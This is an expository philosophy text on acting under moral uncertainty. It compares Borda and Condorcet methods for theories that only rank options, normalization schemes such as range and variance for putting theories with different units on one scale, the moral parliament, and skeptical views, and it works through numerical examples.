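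MacAskill and colleagues reply that a measure should assign each option a size, with all the sizes adding up to 1. An option's score on a theory is the total size of the options below it minus the total size of those above it. If A and B each have size 1/2, A scores 0.1 overall and B scores −0.1. Splitting B into two versions that both theories rank as equal doesn't change these scores. This solves the problem in their example, where someone can flip a switch left or right with the same result.

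It doesn't solve the problem when the theories prefer one version to the other. If B and B′ each have size 1/4 and the rankings are A, B, B′ and B, B′, A, then B beats A by 0.15 to 0.10. Changing the sizes to 0.1 for B and 0.4 for B′ widens B's lead by raising its score to 0.30, because more of the total size now lies below it. Strict preferences between versions are hard to dismiss as a special case, because two ways of doing the same thing will often differ slightly, for example in speed.

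Someone also has to choose the options' sizes, and the choice can change which option wins. In a case from MacAskill and colleagues, a manager choosing among three job applicants has 30% credence in a view that ranks them A, B, C, 30% in one that ranks them B, C, A, and 40% in one that ranks them C, A, B. If the applicants have equal sizes, C wins. If B has size 0.6 and the others have 0.2 each, perhaps because the manager could hire B on more possible dates, A wins. Tarsney objects that every natural way of assigning sizes seems to let irrelevant facts about the situation affect the result.

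Even with equal sizes, removing an option can change how the others rank. Without A, B beats C by 60% to 40%. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively accept this effect. Scoring each option against all conceivable options would avoid it, but nobody could work out those scores. They also note that a common objection to the effect in elections is that voters can exploit it by misreporting their rankings, which theories can't do.

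### Does Borda give theories magnitudes they lack?

Tarsney (2017) argues in *Rationality and Moral Risk* that using Borda for moral theories is "non-arbitrary only on the assumption that there are 'hidden' cardinal values" beneath their rankings. For Kant's three acts, Borda gives failing to help 2 points, lying 1 and murder 0. This makes the two gaps equal, although the theory was called merely ordinal because comparing those gaps made no sense. Nehring (2023), in *Impartial Ordinalism*, similarly describes Borda as using an option's rank to impute preference strength.

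MacAskill and colleagues say the scores are only a way to reach a decision and don't represent choiceworthiness, which answers the objection that the scores misdescribe the theories. But a decision procedure still needs a reason to use equal steps between ranks. Cancellation is meant to provide that reason, but it already assumes the steps are equal.

In a later paper, Tarsney proposes a Condorcet method called the McKelvey uncovered set. Option X covers option Y if X beats Y head to head, X beats everything Y beats, and everything that beats X also beats Y. The method permits every option that no other option covers. It depends only on which option in each pair is more likely to be better, so it needs no points for ranks. It chooses a retrial in the judge's case, and it chooses A in the 60–40 case whether or not anyone divides B.

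Tarsney argues that the method mostly avoids the objection from Updating Consistency. In the commander's case, it permits A, B and D before the change and A, C and D after it, so C, which the theory that gained credence ranks highest, replaces B. The method's drawback is that it often permits several options. In the hiring case, it permits all three applicants, because each beats one of the others and loses to the third.

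### Combining rankings with numbers

Most people who are uncertain about morality will have some credence in theories with magnitudes and some in theories that only rank options. Tarsney compares three ways to weigh them together: adding structure to the theories that have less, removing it from those that have more, and combining similar theories before bringing in the rest. Tarsney thinks all three have serious drawbacks and tentatively defends the third as the least bad.

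MacAskill and colleagues show that combining theories in stages can violate Updating Consistency. Suppose someone has credence 4/9 in an ordinal theory that ranks A above B and B above C. Two other theories share a scale. The first, with credence 2/9, values A, B and C at 20, 10 and 0. The second, with credence 3/9, values them at 0, 10 and 20. Averaging these two, weighted by credence, ranks C first, B second and A third. This ranking has a combined credence of 5/9, so C wins the Borda count. If the person then rejects the theory with credence 2/9, A wins instead, even though the rejected theory ranked A first.

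They therefore tentatively prefer to convert the ordinal theory's ranks into points, put the points on a common scale with the other theories' values, and add everything up at once. A then wins both before and after the change. But this method adds the ordinal theory's points directly to other theories' magnitudes, so it relies even more on the assumption that the steps between ranks are equal.

### Leaving the distances open

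Carr objects both to reducing every theory to a ranking, which discards magnitudes, and to giving ordinal theories arbitrary numbers. Carr instead represents a theory by every set of numbers compatible with it. One decision rule for such theories, V-admissibility, permits an option if at least one of these sets gives it the highest expected choiceworthiness.

Rough information about the size of the gaps between options can settle a choice that a ranking leaves open. In the earlier example with scales from 0 to 10, lying could get any number between 0 and 10 on Kant's scale, so the rule permits both lying and failing to help. But if Kant's theory implied that the gap between murder and lying was larger than the gap between lying and failing to help, lying would get more than 5 and have the higher expected choiceworthiness whatever its exact number.

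Carr accepts that, for theories that only rank options, rules of this kind would be extraordinarily permissive, ruling out an option only if it is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse than that alternative. Where this seems too permissive, Carr suspects that the theories contain more than a ranking.

Carr also identifies a problem with combining several imprecise theories. In one example, two equally probable theories each have two acceptable sets of numbers. If we pair the sets one way, A has an expected choiceworthiness of 4.5 or 0 and B has 1 or 2, so the rule permits both. If we pair them the other way, A has 2.5 or 2 and B always has 1.5, so the rule permits only A. Neither theory determines which pairing is right.

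Carr prefers to replace whole theories with hypotheses about particular acts, such as that an act is acceptable but not admirable, or that it is monstrous. These hypotheses share a scale from the start because people define them in relation to each other. This helps people who can make such judgments, but the magnitudes then come from their judgments rather than from the theories' rankings.

The rules give these verdicts when all the theories are merely ordinal:

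| Rule | Judge | Hiring | 60–40 case after dividing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | guilty | C | A |
| My Favourite Option | guilty | C | A |
| Borda, without a measure | retrial | C | B |
| Uncovered set | retrial | A, B or C | A |
| V-admissibility | any verdict | A, B or C | A or B |

MacAskill and colleagues have shown that people don't have to follow their favorite theory and ignore the rest, even when theories only rank options. The judge's case supports this without assuming equal steps between ranks, since the uncovered set also chooses a retrial. Tarsney and Carr have shown that Borda's equal steps are an extra assumption, one that matters most when no option beats all the others. In the hiring case, their approaches both leave the manager free to hire anyone.

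## How can moral theories with different units be put on one scale?

Two moral theories can each have an interval scale and still share no unit. Total utilitarianism values an outcome by the sum of everyone's happiness, and average utilitarianism by happiness per person. Suppose a policy would increase the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. The sum would double, so the policy is a gain under total utilitarianism but a loss under average utilitarianism. Each theory allows the change to be compared with other changes on its own scale, but neither determines whether the gain under one theory is larger than the loss under the other.

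In *Does MITE Make Right?* (2016), Hedden considers counting one unit of average happiness the same as one unit of total happiness. If average happiness is now x, maximizing expected choiceworthiness then favors a policy that adds 6 billion x to the total and takes x/2 from the average, unless the person deciding is more than 99.9999999916% confident in average utilitarianism. Other exchange rates have the opposite effect. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) points out that if the two theories were scaled to have equal stakes in a world of 10^100 people, average utilitarianism would determine almost every real decision.

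### Giving each theory an equal say

Normalization sets the exchange rate between theories by making some statistic of their values equal. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed equalizing the range, the gap between the best and worst options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to equalize the variance, the average squared distance of a theory's values from their mean. This amounts to dividing each theory's values by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance.

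Suppose someone has equal credence in two theories. Theory 1 assigns options A, B, C and D the values 10, 1, 0 and 0, and theory 2 assigns them 0, 10, 10 and 0. Both ranges are 10, so range normalization ranks B first, with a score of 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 against 1 + 0 = 1 for A. The standard deviations are 4.21 and 5, so variance normalization ranks A first, with a score of 10/4.21 + 0 = 2.38 against 1/4.21 + 10/5 = 2.24 for B. Theory 2 has the larger standard deviation because all its values are at one extreme or the other, while three of theory 1's four values are close together.

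Other statistics are possible too:

| Statistic to equalize | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Best value minus mean | 7.25 | 5 | 1.38 | 2.14 |
| Mean minus worst value | 2.75 | 5 | 3.64 | 2.36 |
| Standard deviation | 4.21 | 5 | 2.38 | 2.24 |
| Average difference between two options | 5.17 | 6.67 | 1.94 | 1.69 |
| Average distance from the median | 2.75 | 5 | 3.64 | 2.36 |

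To choose among them, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues appeal to a principle of "equal say", under which theories with equal credence should have equal influence over a person's decisions. This counts against the two statistics that measure from the mean to one end of the scale. Turning a theory's values upside down shouldn't change its influence, but it does under these two statistics.

One objection to equalizing the ranges of moral theories is that a theory someone almost entirely rejects can decide what they should do. Suppose someone has 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. Equalizing the ranges makes one lie as bad as condemning ten billion people to agony. On this scale, the person shouldn't lie to a murderer at the door to save their family, even if their credence in the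 ban falls to 0.000001%. Variance normalization gives utilitarianism more weight, because most options lie far from either of its extremes.

### Two arguments for variance

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues make equal say precise in two ways. One is geometric. A theory that values all options equally has no influence on any decision, so a theory's distance from the nearest such "uniform" theory can measure its say. If we treat theory 1's four values as the coordinates of a point, the nearest uniform theory values every option at theory 1's mean, 2.75. The straight-line distance is

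√(7.25² + 1.75² + 2.75² + 2.75²) = 8.41.

For theory 2 the distance is 10. With four options, each distance is twice the theory's standard deviation, so equalizing the distances is the same as equalizing the variances.

The result depends on how we measure distance. Summing the absolute deviations leads to the median rule, and taking only the largest deviation leads to range normalization. Straight-line distance is the only distance in this family that treats all directions alike, but this mathematically appealing property is hardly a moral reason to choose it.

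The other argument comes from voting power. If the credence in one theory rises by a tiny amount, and we don't know what the other theories favor, the chance that this reverses the order of two options is proportional to the gap between them on that theory. Making this chance equal for all theories means equalizing the average gap between options. But according to the theory, a reversal also matters more when the gap is larger. The chance multiplied by the gap is proportional to the square of the gap, and equalizing the average squared gap is the same as equalizing the variance.

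Variance is the only statistic that both arguments can support, so it has the best claim to represent equal say among the theories. This does not settle whether equal say is the right aim.

### Normalizing one choice at a time

Lockhart's rule normalizes the theories afresh in each choice. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every method of this kind can produce cycles. Their example has three theories:

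| Theory | Credence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 40% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| S | 30% | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| T | 30% | 1 | 2 | 0 |

When only two options are available, each theory has a single gap between their values, and every method makes that gap equal across theories, so the option with more credence behind it wins. B beats A by 70% to 30%, C beats B by 70% to 30%, and A beats C by 60% to 40%, which forms a cycle. The cycle disappears if we keep the values in the table for every choice, because A, B and C then have expected values of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1.

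Gustafsson adds that both range and variance normalization fail in the earlier case where Alice expects a new argument to change her credences. She has only two options at each choice, so both methods follow the more probable theory and lead her to the plan that is worse on both theories. Gustafsson concludes that an approach can avoid such plans only if it compares theories or lets options that are no longer available affect the choice.

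Alice's problem comes from changing the exchange rate between her two choices. If she kept one rate for both, even an arbitrary one, she would be maximizing a weighted sum of each plan's expected values on the two theories, and a plan that is worse on both theories can't have the highest sum.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend normalizing across all the choices a person might face, weighted by the person's "fundamental prior", the probabilities the person would assign before having any evidence. This also lets the stakes under each theory vary from one choice to another. A decision about whether to lie can then matter little under utilitarianism and a great deal under Kant's ethics. Normalizing within that one choice would make the stakes equal under both theories.

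But almost nobody knows where an option falls among all the options they could conceivably face. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that they are defining which choice is right, not offering a usable procedure. Gustafsson raises the deeper difficulty that total utilitarianism has no best or worst possible outcome, so its range is undefined. Its variance may be undefined too, unless the prior gives extreme outcomes little enough weight. It is also hard to see why the probabilities someone would have assigned before seeing any evidence should determine what is conscientious now.

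### Why no method stood out

Stuart Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, which describes joint work with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, reports that the search for a principled normalization in a certain sense failed. Under every method they considered, removing an option can change how the others compare, and misreporting a theory's values can sometimes produce a result that the theory ranks higher. Range normalization, the crudest method, did best on other tests.

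One test is whether adding an exact copy of an option changes which option is chosen. In the example with options A to D, adding a copy of A changes the standard deviations to 4.75 and 4.90. A's score falls to 2.11 and B's becomes 2.25, so variance normalization switches from A to B. The ranges don't change. As with the Borda count, dividing A's weight between the two versions helps if they are just finer descriptions of A. Gustafsson objects that dividing the weight doesn't help when the copy is an additional option, because the two then have more weight together than A had alone.

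Irrelevant information can also change how much weight variance normalization gives a theory. Suppose accepting a proposal is worth 10 on some theory and rejecting it is worth 0, so the standard deviation is 5. Now suppose the proposal is equally likely to be in red or blue ink, and the options are the four policies that specify whether to accept it for each color. Their expected values are 10, 5, 5 and 0, so the standard deviation falls to 3.54, while the range stays at 10. If the proposal matters only to this theory, variance normalization now gives the theory 1.41 times as much weight as before.

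Armstrong nonetheless finds range normalization conceptually suspect, because the worst possible outcome helps set the scale, which seems to invite extortion. Armstrong prefers the best value minus the mean, which measures how much a person can gain by choosing well instead of at random. This is one of the statistics that fail when we negate a theory's values.

In *Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness*, Leicht (2023) proposes giving each theory the same total to distribute over the options. The aim is to give theories equal influence while remaining sensitive to stakes, since the shares are almost equal when a theory's values for the options differ little. But the shares depend on where each theory's zero lies. If a theory assigns options A to D values of 10, 1, 0 and 0, A gets 82 percentage points more of the total than B. Adding 10 to every value,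 a permissible transformation of an interval scale, cuts this lead to 18 points. Fixing the zero at the worst option would make the method equivalent to equalizing the mean minus the worst value.

### Does equal say erase real stakes?

MacAskill and colleagues compare two forms of utilitarianism that agree about humans but disagree about whether animals matter. On the natural way of comparing them, their values are:

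| Outcome | Only humans matter | Animals matter too | Animals matter too, after equalizing ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sentient creatures | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 humans | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| 100 humans and 800 animals | 100 | 500 | 100 |

If someone comes to believe that animals matter but changes their mind about nothing else, range normalization implies that they must now believe humans matter only a fifth as much as before. Equalizing the variance has nearly the same effect, reducing the value of the 100 humans from 100 to 22.

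The same thing happens in reverse when someone stops valuing things. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Meursault, who stops believing first that art has value, then that other people matter, and finally that his own happiness does. Less and less seems to be at stake for him. If normalization described the real stakes, each loss would make whatever remained more important, until the last loss reduced everything to zero at once.

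A defender of equal say could appeal to fairness, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge the obvious reply, that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. They distinguish three things that normalization might be for:

- It could describe how much is really at stake on each theory. The examples of the animals and Meursault count strongly against this, and Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on it.
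- It could deliberately reduce the influence of theories with enormous stakes, so that a 0.0001% credence in a near-absolute ban on lying doesn't control almost every decision about whether to lie.
- It could supply a scale for theories that have no factual exchange rate.

MacAskill and colleagues reject shrinking a theory's stakes just because they are large. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The enormous stakes were no reason to treat the destruction of the planet as less bad than it would be. If tiny chances of huge losses influence decisions too much, that is a problem for expected value in general, and it arises with uncertainty about facts as much as with uncertainty about morality.

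The objection doesn't apply to the third purpose, because giving theories equal say can't erase a fact about their relative stakes when no such fact exists. MacAskill and colleagues use variance normalization only in this case, so they still need a way to tell which theories are comparable.

### The search for a factual scale

Jacob Ross and Andrew Sepielli suggest looking for cases on which theories agree. If two theories give the same ratio between two gaps in value, we treat each gap as equally large on both theories. For example, average and total utilitarianism agree about worlds with one person. If that person's happiness could be 10, 4 or 2, the gap between 10 and 4 is three times the gap between 4 and 2 on both theories, so we could use these gaps to match the theories' units.

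Hedden shows that this leads to a contradiction. The theories also agree on the ratio when two people each have a happiness of 10, 4 or 2. Matching their units in that case makes a unit of average happiness worth two units of total happiness, while the one-person case made them equal. Sepielli has since abandoned the proposal.

Even when two theories clearly overlap, it may be unclear which part they share. Suppose someone has 50% credence that human welfare matters ten times as much as animal welfare and 50% that they matter equally. If we assume that human welfare has the same value on both views, animal welfare is worth on average 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55 times as much as human welfare. If we instead assume that animal welfare has the same value on both, human welfare is worth on average 5.5 times as much as animal welfare, so animal welfare is worth about 0.18 times as much as human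 welfare.

Ross and Stefan Riedener start instead from judgments about what to do under moral uncertainty. Suppose someone thinks they should order a vegetarian meal rather than veal if and only if their credence in Peter Singer's view of animals exceeds 1%. The choice must then matter about a hundred times as much on Singer's view as on the traditional one. Riedener proved that if all such judgments and each theory's ranking satisfy axioms like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, the theories can be given units on which the judgments maximize expected choiceworthiness.

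For example, if someone is indifferent to the population policy at 50% credence in each theory, a unit of average happiness is worth 12 billion units of total happiness. If the policy instead raised the population to 48 billion, with average happiness still halved, the gain in total happiness would be three times as large, so the person should oppose the policy only if their credence in average utilitarianism exceeded 75%.

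Hedden has few intuitions of this kind and wanted a theory that would provide them. MacAskill and colleagues object that the method gets the explanation backward, because people think a 20% chance that Singer is right is enough reason to donate only if they already believe that a lot is at stake if he is. Both objections are fair if the method is supposed to explain what makes comparisons true. The method can still help someone who is confident about a few cases make consistent decisions in others.

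In their own explanation, MacAskill and colleagues treat choiceworthiness like mass. Many people think that the world would be different if everything had twice the mass, even though all the ratios between masses would be the same. Likewise, two theories could agree on every ratio of differences in choiceworthiness while everything mattered twice as much on one of them. On this view, an option has an amount of choiceworthiness in itself, so amounts can be compared between theories.

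This explains what a comparison could mean, but doesn't help much in finding the right one. MacAskill and colleagues suggest spreading credence over versions of a theory with different stakes. We can dismiss some versions, such as a prioritarianism (the view that benefits to worse-off people matter more) on which an extra year of life for someone in a rich country is worth a million times as much as it is on utilitarianism. Such judgments can rule out absurd exchange rates, but they leave a wide range of reasonable ones.

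### Bargaining without a common unit

Another approach is to imagine a moral parliament, an idea first suggested by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to our credence in it, and the delegates negotiate before voting. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) favors a version in which the delegates believe that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. This belief gives even large groups a reason to compromise. The option with the most votes actually wins, so an unpopular option can't win by luck.

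Suppose two theories have equal credence. One values option A at 10 and B at 0, and the other does the reverse. Both value a compromise, C, at 6. Without a deal, the delegates expect equal chances of A and B, which is worth 5 to each side, so they should agree on C. Multiplying the first theory's values by ten wouldn't change this, because each side compares C only with that equal chance of A and B, on its own scale. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness with the new values would choose A, with an expected value of 50, over C, with 33.

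Newberry and Ord also argue that some parliaments could choose compromises that would not maximize expected choiceworthiness at any exchange rate. C would be such a compromise if both theories valued it at 4. But delegates who judge lotteries by their average value would reject C, since a lottery with equal chances of A and B is worth 5 under each theory.

The parliament gives theories equal say by basing their influence on credence alone. If it handles one decision at a time, a theory with much at stake gets no extra votes, and the choices can form cycles. If it handles many decisions together, delegates can trade votes on matters they consider minor for support on important ones. Newberry and Ord note that the problem disappears only if the parliament settles every decision of a person's life at once, which nobody could work out in practice.

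### Refusing to compare

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* calls it unclear how, if at all, expected utility theory extends to uncertainty about morality itself. Hedden thinks we should probably stop trying to extend it, and suggests that no important sense of "ought" depends on a person's uncertainty about fundamental moral principles. In 2014, Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman instead responded to the lack of a common unit by defending the view that one should follow the most probable moral theory.

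Some theories don't provide values to compare. Hedden gives the example of a view on which donating $1,000 is admirable but optional. Someone choosing between keeping the money and giving it online may do either, and the same is true of a choice between keeping it and mailing it. But anyone who gives should do so online, because the money arrives sooner. If permissible options must have equal value, keeping the money would have to be equal in value to both ways of giving, which is impossible because giving online is better than mailing.

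MacAskill and colleagues reply that total skepticism would rule out comparisons of stakes across moral views that people readily understand, such as the claim that killing animals is far worse if animals have rights than if they don't. This reply is persuasive for views that differ on one issue, but it doesn't show how to convert between the units of average and total utilitarianism.

Refusing to compare theories doesn't avoid exchange rates either. If the theories have interval scales and a person can randomize between plans, any plan that no alternative beats according to every theory maximizes expected choiceworthiness at some exchange rate. Gustafsson's case shows what can happen to someone who doesn't keep to one rate. The skeptics may be right that moral theories don't supply the rate, but then the person acting must choose it.
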